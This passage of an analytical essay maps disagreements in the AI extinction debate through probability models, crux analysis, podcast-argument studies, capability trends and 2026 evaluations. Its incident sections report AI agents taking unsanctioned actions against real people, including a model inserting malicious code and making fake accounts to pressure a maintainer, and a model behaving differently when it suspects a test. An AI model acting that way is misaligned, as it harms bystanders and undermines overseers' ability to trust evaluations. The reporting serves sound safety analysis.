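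| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 20% | 2.6% | 0.74% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 5.1% | 0.37% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.37% | | |

The two totals are 4.8 percentage points apart. If Carlsmith accepted the sceptic's 10% for premise 3, his total would fall by 3.9 points, which is 81% of the gap. If the sceptic accepted Carlsmith's 40% instead, the sceptic's total would rise by only 1.1 points, or 23% of the gap. The same disagreement has a smaller effect on the sceptic's total because the calculation multiplies premise 3 by the other figures, and the sceptic's are lower.

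"Premise 3 explains 81% of the disagreement" is therefore true only if you start from one person's estimates. The shares also don't add up to 100%. If you start from Carlsmith's estimates, the shares for the four disputed premises add up to 187%. Ratios avoid both problems. Carlsmith's total is about 14 times the sceptic's, with premise 3 accounting for a factor of 4 and the other three disputed premises together for a factor of about 3.5. Premise 3 is the largest single disagreement by any of these measures, so these two people should argue about it first.

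The calculation assumes that a person can change one figure and leave the rest alone, which is often unrealistic. A sceptic who learned that safe systems were much harder to build than expected would probably become more worried about premises 4 and 5 too. Carlsmith warns about this and adds that using more premises tends to push the product down, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, although he admits he was already used to the longer version.

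His numbers are also unstable. Multiplying low and high estimates for the premises gave products from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He treats the product as a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe, since somebody without a strong incentive might still build a dangerous system out of curiosity. The map is more useful for locating disagreements than for estimating the risk.

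### From one route to many

Carlsmith's argument follows a single route to catastrophe. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the wider debate, building on an earlier diagram of its cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map starts with general beliefs about AI and the analogies people use for it, then covers how AI might reach a high level of intelligence and how suddenly its abilities might improve. A separate part deals with whether training could produce a system that pursues its own goals. The remaining parts cover whether safety research would help and how people might lose control.

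The same project later turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, with sliders for the reader's own estimates. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents it alongside estimates from reviewers Open Philanthropy had asked to comment on his report. The median reviewer's estimates implied a 9.15% chance of catastrophe, but reviewers differed so much that the project fitted a probability distribution to their opinions. On that distribution, about one expert in ten would put the chance above 17%. A few reviewers gave no overall figure because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem. Bender presumably wouldn't give one either, since she denies that "AI" names a coherent set of technologies and so has nothing to enter for premise 1.

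The project is hopeful about such models partly because of a dispute over abandoned oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had disagreed for decades. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the same plan, and California wrote it into law. This is encouraging, but the oil platform model included what each party wanted and could choose to do. The AI model calculates only how likely a catastrophe is, so it could help people who disagree about that probability but not people who want different things from AI policy.

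### The 2026 map and its crux analysis

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, published a simpler map in 2026. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, who led the team, cites two extremes of opinion on extinction: below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and above 99.99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. To give such people a structure they could share, the team used a tree in which every branch divides the possible futures in two. The first division is between futures in which AI makes the catastrophe more likely and all the others:

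P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

Here E is the catastrophe happening within a period such as thirty years, and A is the set of futures in which AI makes it more likely. P(E | A) is the probability of the catastrophe in those futures. The tree divides A by whether the main danger comes from one AI system or several. If it comes from one, more branches separate systems that have an internal model of the danger from those that don't, and systems that expect the catastrophe from those that cause it by mistake. Before drawing the tree, the team had given little thought to mistakes by well-meaning AI, but they came to consider them significantly more likely.

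The site's crux analysis compares two people's trees by replacing one figure in the first person's tree with the second person's, recalculating the first person's total, and reporting how far it has moved towards the second person's total. Then it does the same in the other direction. In Herrington's example, one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if several AI systems are the main danger, and the other gives 15%. Adopting the other's figure moves the first person's total by 2.2 percentage points and the second person's by 2.4. Each shift is the five-point difference multiplied by that person's own probability of being on that branch, which works out at 44% for the first and 48% for the second.

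Agreeing on one figure can also move two people's overall estimates further apart. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both see a 50% chance that AI makes catastrophe more likely. If it does, the pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and the optimist at 10%. If it doesn't, the pessimist puts it at 2% and the optimist at 6%, perhaps because the optimist worries more about nuclear war. Their overall estimates are 21% and 8%, a gap of 13 points. If the optimist then persuades the pessimist to accept the 6% figure, the pessimist's estimate rises to 23% and the gap grows to 15 points, because their disagreement about nuclear war no longer offsets part of their disagreement about AI.

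The two people now disagree about one thing instead of two, but a mediator who looked only at the totals would think this conversation had gone badly.

Crux analysis measures how far a total would move if one person persuaded the other. Unlike the formula for the value of information, it doesn't account for how likely that is. The ready-made views that the site attributes to famous people are an AI model's guesses based on public statements, and those people have not endorsed them.

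Readers of Herrington's post objected to the choice of branches. One thought that whether an AI has an internal model of catastrophe was basically irrelevant, and wanted to know instead how suddenly AI would improve, whether current safety techniques would keep working, and whether governments would take the risk seriously. Another said the most important question was whether countries would agree to a strong treaty banning the technology. Herrington answered that in any shared structure some parts will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. That is a fair defence of the branches he included, but it doesn't address the missing ones. If two people disagree mainly about a treaty and the tree has no branch for it, their disagreement will be spread across their other figures and the crux analysis will identify the wrong crux.

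### How "Why They Disagree" maps a debate

Koçak and colleagues started from what people had said, whereas Carlsmith and the MTAIR project worked out the arguments first and then asked people for numbers. They used the long interviews about technology and other subjects in episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then extracted the conclusions and the premises behind them. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, usually with four to seven premises each. At every stage, two models worked independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

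The models sorted premises into five types:

- factual: something is or was the case
- forecast: something will happen
- causal: one thing produces, prevents or changes another
- definitional: what a term means or covers
- evaluative: something is good or bad

The first two types belong to conjecture, and the other three roughly match cause, definition and quality. No type matches procedure, so a premise about who should decide has to go under one of the other headings.

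Koçak and colleagues labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral and paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, even if the two guests had never met. The models first excluded pairs of conclusions that one person could hold without contradiction. In the remaining pairs, they looked for premises that made incompatible claims about the same thing. Finally, they classed a disagreement as derivative if it would disappear once the two speakers settled another one, and as a root disagreement if it would not.

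The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both think extinction would be terrible, illustrates the method. LeCun argued that the risks are manageable because AI will improve gradually and developers can add safeguards along the way. Yampolskiy argued that permanent control is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. The models added a premise he had left out, that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. They found seven disagreements between the two men, three of which were roots. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal disagreement about whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the ones that go wrong. The third is about whether people's record of finding countermeasures to each new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt. The other four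 all depend on the first, including a dispute about whether AI safety is more like perpetual motion or the steady improvement of jet engines.

### Results for extinction, jobs and companionship

Koçak and colleagues applied the method to extinction, jobs, and AI's effect on human relationships. Much of the argument about relationships is about AI companions. The percentages below for root disagreements are averages over the pairs in which the models found at least one disagreement between premises.

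| | Extinction | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs that truly conflict | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Causal roots | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast roots | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual roots | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative roots | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional roots | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

On extinction, most optimists and pessimists contradict each other, and about two-thirds of their root disagreements concern causes or forecasts. Facts make up 38.6% of the two sides' premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements, while forecasts make up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the root disagreements. Values make up 16.6% of the premises and 11.1% of the root disagreements, a statistically significant difference.

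The debate about jobs depends even more on forecasts, above all on whether new work will replace the old as it has after earlier inventions. Values also matter in some comparisons. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about two causal questions: whether the gains will spread widely, and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about two questions of value, one of which is whether a change that benefits people on average but harms many of them calls for urgent action. Müller and Spielkamp's objection about basic rights raises much the same question.

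Only a quarter of the opposed pairs on companionship actually conflict. An optimist may say that chatbots comfort lonely people and a pessimist may say that they manipulate their users, and both can be right. Where speakers do conflict, 40% of the root disagreements are about values or definitions. Eugenia Kuyda, who created a companion chatbot, cited measurements showing that it makes people feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute those measurements but based his argument on the value of real human contact.

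Values appear to play a greater role in this debate, but this is uncertain. Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the roots with its share of the premises, as they had for extinction. Evaluative roots were 4.0 percentage points more common than expected (95% confidence interval −8.8 to +17.2), and definitional roots were 6.4 points more common (−1.1 to +16.7). Neither difference is statistically significant, because the debate contains only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

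### How well people checked the models

Two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from thirty of the summaries, then judged the models' extractions from the same thirty. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. By June 2026, with a newer version of the system, both fully accepted 196 of 200, and neither found any invented content. The second round reused the same thirty summaries, so it is weaker evidence of how the system performs on new material. The students also checked the extractions against model-written summaries, so they could not catch a guest's point that a summary had left out.

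Koçak and colleagues report no similar human check of the later steps, which determine whether two speakers conflict and over what type of premise. All the percentages in the table depend on those steps, and the evidence that the steps are reliable is mostly agreement between the models. On extinction, both of the first two models found the conflict in the final list 74.2% of the time, but they placed it on exactly the same premises only 59.9% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type in 84.6% of cases. This agreement is fairly good, but models may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

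Some of the published classifications are doubtful. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called AI systems that capture human intimacy "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction", and the models recorded this as a factual premise, although it is at least partly a judgement about how bad those systems are. The study doesn't estimate how often the models classify strong condemnation as fact. If they do so often, the study will underestimate disagreement about values.

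Disagreements about evidence don't have their own type either. The investor Marc Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk are untestable, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, describes in detail how a system might escape. The models classified this root disagreement as factual. But when Koçak and colleagues corrected irregular labels by hand, they classified disputes over the validity of evidence or methods as evaluative. They acknowledge that such disputes may need separate treatment.

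These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but the main finding on extinction probably still holds. Causal and forecast roots outnumber evaluative ones by almost six to one. A months-long Forecasting Research Institute study of cruxes, in which opposed forecasters talked directly with each other, also found that differences in values were not the main cause of disagreement.

### Optimists and pessimists are not the two camps

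The finding about extinction compares people who expect it with people who don't. The present-harms camp has no obvious place in this comparison of optimists with pessimists, since both camps that want limits on AI are worried about the technology. Koçak and colleagues assigned attitudes topic by topic, so a guest who dismisses extinction because they think the real problem lies elsewhere counts as an optimist on extinction. The AI researcher Sergey Levine, for example, said that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from AI that is too capable. The study classifies this conclusion as both optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about the safety and reliability of AI systems.

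The paper's catalogue of arguments gives a rough count of the guests who hold the present-harms position. On the optimistic side of the extinction debate, four speakers say the real risk is that AI worsens social and economic harms such as bias, fraud and unemployment. Another four say that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions, which is an accelerationist's complaint, or crowds out real concerns, which is a complaint from the present-harms camp. On the pessimistic side, one speaker says that talk of a superintelligent uprising distracts from present dangers. That makes at most nine people, or fewer if any appear twice. A generous count could add the eight who say the danger comes from human misuse, such as surveillance and manipulation. Even then the group would be small in a debate with 193 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and arguments like LeCun's and Andreessen's would still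 make up most of the optimistic side.

The study's pairing method also keeps the two camps apart. Someone who fears mass unemployment and someone who fears extinction may both be pessimists about jobs, and the method never compares two pessimists. If it does pair their conclusions under the heading of extinction, the next step will probably remove the pair, because the models were told not to count differences of emphasis, or parallel arguments about different problems, as disagreements. That rule is sensible for finding contradictions, but the dispute between the camps is largely about emphasis. The 2023 statements by the Center for AI Safety and Mitchell, for example, are compatible, so they would be excluded from the results.

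The low figure for values needs the same caution. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a debate about whether it will happen leaves little room for disagreement about values. (There are exceptions. One optimist on the podcast thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because the AI might go on to do something interesting.) The camps disagree about how to weigh a possible extinction against injuries people are suffering now, and the study did not test that comparison. It provides good evidence that disagreements about the likelihood of extinction come mainly from disagreements about causes and forecasts, but very little evidence about why the two camps disagree.

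### Where claims about justice and power fit

The question at the top of a map determines which claims can appear on it. Carlsmith reasonably limits his report to AI systems that seek power for themselves. This excludes scenarios in which AI "empower[s] human actors in the wrong ways", such as a government using AI to make itself impossible to remove. Herrington's tree is more flexible, since users can replace "existential catastrophe" with any other event, such as "a false arrest based on face recognition", and calculate its probability. But a person arrested this way says that the arrest was unjust and that somebody should answer for it, and no probability in the tree represents either claim.

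Some maps of the extinction debate do include power. In the catalogue by Koçak and colleagues, seven speakers warn that a few companies or states could use AI to control whole populations, perhaps permanently. The whole podcast contains 138 conclusions about concentrated corporate and state power, 101 of them pessimistic. But in the extinction debate, power counts only as a possible route to catastrophe. Someone who thinks it is wrong for a handful of companies to make decisions for everyone, whether or not disaster follows, is making a different argument.

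People who hold such views tend to reject the question itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and asked them for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk. One answered that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another said the misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from slow damage to society, such as growing inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world. Recording either answer as a low estimate for one of Carlsmith's premises would hide the disagreement.

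A map with "What should AI policy deal with first?" at the top could include all these claims. Carlsmith's 5% would be one of several premises. The map would also need a premise about how much weight to give a 5% chance of catastrophe relative to harms that are certain. Two people could disagree about that premise even if they agreed on every number in his table.

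## Disagreement about what will happen and why

Koçak and colleagues found in their podcast study that most of the root disagreements about extinction concerned causes and forecasts. The present-harms camp enters the same dispute when it calls extinction speculative. It also makes its own forecasts about lost jobs and what regulation would achieve.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises:

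1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, near-extinction, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The argument covers the next few thousand years. If humanity survives that long, one of the premises must be false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four main ways a premise could fail, which they call survival stories.

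| Survival story | Premise that fails | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 1 | The science proves too hard | Progress has been fast, and money and talent keep arriving |
| Cultural plateau | 1 | Humanity bans the research | The whole world must agree, and everyone has a reason to cheat |
| Alignment | 2 | The systems' goals give them no reason to destroy people | People and AI systems would compete for resources and control |
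| Oversight | 2 | People detect and disable dangerous systems | Safety measures must stay almost perfect for a very long time |

The four stories act as layers of safety. Humanity perishes only if every layer fails, so the probability of doom is a product:

P(doom) = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄

Each F is the probability that one layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every layer an even chance of failing gets about 6%, while someone who is 90% confident that each layer will hold gets 0.01%, roughly the figure Herrington cites for LeCun.

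Cappelen and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out a significant risk without unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. The arithmetic alone doesn't establish this, since 69% confidence in each layer brings the total risk below 1%. The argument also depends on how hard it is for the later layers to work. Oversight matters only once the systems are extremely powerful and have dangerous goals, so being 69% confident in it means expecting people to restrain such systems for thousands of years.

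### The first premise: will AI become extremely powerful?

Newport denies the first premise when he writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines. Bender's objection to the term "AI" applies to the premise's wording. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers raised a related doubt in 2023 in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They point out that researchers in their field don't agree that superintelligence is possible, and that human intelligence may be too varied to reduce to scores on a set of tasks.

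Yet they leave much of the premise unchallenged. They accept that AI already outperforms people at many tasks and will soon do so at many more, and they assume superintelligence for the sake of argument. They also think that flawed AI that isn't very intelligent could kill millions of people, for example as part of an automated nuclear strike system.

The existential-risk camp can answer the doubt about intelligence without defining the word. Cappelen and colleagues argue that millions of systems at roughly human level, controlling much of the economy and many weapons, would be dangerous enough. This also weakens Bender's objection, because a forecaster can describe what the software will be able to do without using the word "AI". Another argument is that once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement will speed up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Cappelen and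 colleagues concede that current methods may never produce good planning, or may run out of human writing to learn from. But they think these obstacles matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia.

That last reply shows that these claims cover different periods. A critic who says that nobody will build such systems by 2035 contradicts Hubinger, whose estimate covers the next ten years, but not a premise about the next few thousand years. The timing matters for policy because a danger that is centuries away would leave plenty of time to deal with present harms first. Anyone who uses the two-premise argument to set this year's priorities therefore needs a much stronger first premise than the one Cappelen and colleagues defend.

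### The second premise: would powerful AI destroy humanity?

Richards and colleagues dispute the second premise. They identify three ways one species causes another's extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI at present. People supply AI with electricity, chips and networks, so a superintelligent system would presumably see that it needs them and try to preserve them. It could do without people only if machines ran the entire supply chain, from mines to chip factories, and each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" where people could intervene.

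Under this argument, a system that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive whatever its aims are, even if developers can't control those aims. Richards and colleagues accept that this reason might disappear in a fully automated economy, where a superintelligent system could decide that people are superfluous.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that several pressures push towards conflict. An AI system could be safe without admirable morals if, for example, it cared only about pure mathematics and could pursue it without getting in anyone's way. But companies want AI workers that help them beat other firms, and nearly every goal requires energy and materials that people want too. A system with harmless goals might still resist attempts to control it. A laboratory that built a system that left people alone would have nothing to sell, so the laboratory would go back to work on a more useful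 one.

The checkpoints also work only if people notice them and are willing to stop. Cappelen and colleagues expect stopping to become harder as AI becomes part of private life, culture and the economy. A superintelligent system might also persuade people to build what it needs. Richards and colleagues anticipate this argument about persuasion, and recommend work on the manipulation and fraud that AI already makes easier. The existential-risk camp can support that work and still doubt that defences against today's scammers would be enough against a superintelligent system.

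These exchanges involve four questions that people often answer together:

- How fast will capabilities grow?
- Will AI systems acquire harmful aims?
- Can people recover from a failure?
- Will institutions respond in time?

A person can be confident about one of these questions and unsure about the rest. In 2023, Richards and colleagues asked what would turn extinction from a "purely hypothetical threat" into a realistic one. The evidence from 2026 is strongest on the first question and weakest on the third.

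### How fast capabilities are growing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

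The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

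Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are little harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, when horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

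A larger doubt concerns work that is hard to check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too, and the newest have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations in a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a likely reason why models do better on work that is easy to check. Developers can train models by trial and error most easily where a computer can check the answer, so the recent acceleration may be smaller on other work.

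Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Benchmarks imply that AI can complete tasks at an 80% success rate that are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same model, and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes. The gap is too large to ignore, but an 80% threshold exaggerates it if many workplace requests are vague or impossible. If a quarter of requests were impossible for anyone, no system could reach 80%.

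Evidence on recursive self-improvement also comes from METR, which in November published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main findings were that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

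Together, these results make a technical plateau in the next few years look much less likely than it did in 2023, at least for work that a computer can check. They also weaken Newport's argument, because AI systems now help to build their successors whether or not anyone knows how to design a superintelligent one. The results provide no information about what a more capable system would try to do.

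### Whether systems acquire harmful aims

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those cases came from 43 runs with the company's own model, Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

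During the attack, the model described its targets as characters in the exercise, so the incident might have been an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this explanation in simulations. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary the model used to keep track of its work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

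Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also attacked frequently in situations where they acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. A seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test. If so, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act when it did not suspect a test.

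These findings refute the strongest version of the 2023 objection, that AI systems acting against people's wishes exist only in thought experiments. A capable model working on an ordinary assignment used methods nobody had authorised, and its answers to direct questions did not reliably match its behaviour.

The second premise requires much more than this. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the exercise it had been given, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it wanted power for any purpose of its own. People concerned about existential risk can reply that their argument never required malice, because almost any goal can give a system a reason to take power away from people. It is unclear whether this tendency will grow as models become more capable or shrink with better training. The weaker results for newer Anthropic models are some evidence that better training helps, though those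 models may have recognised the test.

Someone in the present-harms camp could say of the same incident that an institute connected a powerful product to the internet without the safeguards its maker normally uses, and that strangers bore the risk. This account is also accurate, and it fits the "Stochastic Parrots" group's view of what causes harm. It leads to demands for liability and stricter testing rules, while a focus on the model's behaviour leads to research on training. The two explanations are compatible, since the incident required both the permissive settings and a model that would exploit them.

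### Whether people could recover from a failure

AISI contained the July activity within about an hour of discovering it, but Anthropic took much longer to find one of its own cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. The company's first search missed one from January 2026, and nobody noticed it for more than half a year. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

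People recovered from each of these failures, but they may not recover from similar failures by more capable models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

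The review was fairly lightweight. It relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers AI that automates AI research. It also agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

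Each camp can cite these reviews. A critic can fairly say that independent evaluators judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in the summer of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with talk of an emergency already under way. The existential-risk camp can answer that limited capability is only a temporary protection. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they became about two and a half times as long between mid-July and early December. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that models may have hidden capabilities and that their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

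None of this evidence measures the chance of a failure that people could not reverse. People were able to investigate every recorded failure afterwards. A long list of such cases would show that small failures are common and usually manageable, but it would provide little evidence about a system that could hide its actions or prevent people from shutting it down.

### Whether institutions would respond in time

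Cappelen and colleagues think a ban on dangerous research would require decision-makers to believe in the danger, judge that it outweighs the benefits, and coordinate with their rivals. They quote an interview in which Amodei said, "Right now, we don't have an emergency." By September 2026 Amodei was publicly calling for a slowdown, so at least one important decision-maker had met the first condition. Coordination had not followed. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Amodei's company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Cappelen and colleagues would predict this in a race, because a firm that stops alone gives up the rewards while its rivals continue to create the risk.

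Accidents might change this. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and several nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. But air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and neither has led to a general ban. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident is more likely to produce a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if a small adjustment can't fix the problem.

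The July incident meets only the second condition. It was small, and there were obvious adjustments to make, such as turning off internet access and improving monitoring. AISI made sensible changes like these, but they also show how an institution can respond promptly without reconsidering whether companies should build more powerful systems.

Both camps have some difficulty being consistent about what institutions can do. Richards and colleagues expect people to intervene at future checkpoints, while many in the present-harms camp complain that governments have failed to enforce existing laws against discrimination. If regulators cannot enforce those laws, which is the easier task, the checkpoints are not very reassuring. The existential-risk camp expects competition to undermine voluntary restraint, yet many of its members hope for international agreements that would require far more restraint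 from far more parties. Each side could respond by explaining why institutions would do better in the cases its argument depends on. For instance, governments may act faster when their own survival is at stake than when the victims have little political influence.

### What researchers expect

A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, published by Grace and colleagues in 2024, found widespread concern about extinction, but estimates depended on the question. The median was 5% when the survey asked about AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% when it asked about people's inability to control AI causing it. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. Different people answered the two versions, but the higher median for the narrower question suggests that many researchers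 don't have a settled estimate.

A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts examined why they disagree about catastrophic risk. Respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek power and resources. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about such concepts. This could mean that learning the arguments persuades people, or that people who are already worried read about them.

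All three surveys predate the 2026 evidence, and the track records of forecasters give further grounds for caution about such estimates.

Drawing on a METR assessment, Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that such rapid progress would be likely to kill everyone. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws on the same assessment and now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but considers it only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence.

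The difference comes from dividing the feedback loop into three stages: better models do more research work, more work produces more research progress, and progress produces better models. METR's evidence strongly supports the first stage. The second could still fail if researchers, human or artificial, have too little computing power to test their ideas. Davidson's caution therefore concerns the first premise, and someone could share it while agreeing with Mowshowitz about what superintelligence would do. Naam doubts the pace even before the second stage, because the workplace data show much slower improvement. Richards and colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" because the AI would have to overcome so many physical obstacles first.

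### Jobs: a forecast from the present-harms camp

The present-harms camp also relies on forecasts and causal claims, most clearly about lost work. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Goldman sees pressure on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology, but also estimates that construction linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

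None of these figures measures how many jobs AI has eliminated. A company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another may stop hiring because of AI and never appear in the count. To isolate the effect of AI, an economist has to estimate how many people would have had work without it, which nobody can observe directly.

Call centres are stronger evidence because chatbots do similar work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry's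 own association counted about 60,000 more workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) in The Straits Times. The timing makes AI a plausible cause of the global decline, but the Philippine growth suggests firms may also be moving work between countries.

Anyone who wants policy to address job losses first must also predict that the losses will continue, that displaced workers will not find comparable jobs on their own, and that a particular remedy would help. These forecasts are uncertain, but they are easier to test than forecasts of extinction because earlier technologies provide comparisons and new figures come out every month. A government can also change a policy that fails. Some present harms need hardly any forecasting. Someone arrested because of a false face-recognition match has been harmed however AI develops, although the claim that new rules would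 prevent similar arrests still depends on a prediction about cause and effect.

### Facts or rank

People who warn of existential risk from AI mostly dispute how much priority present harms should get, and seldom whether those harms exist. Their arguments often depend on evidence that AI companies fail to control their products.

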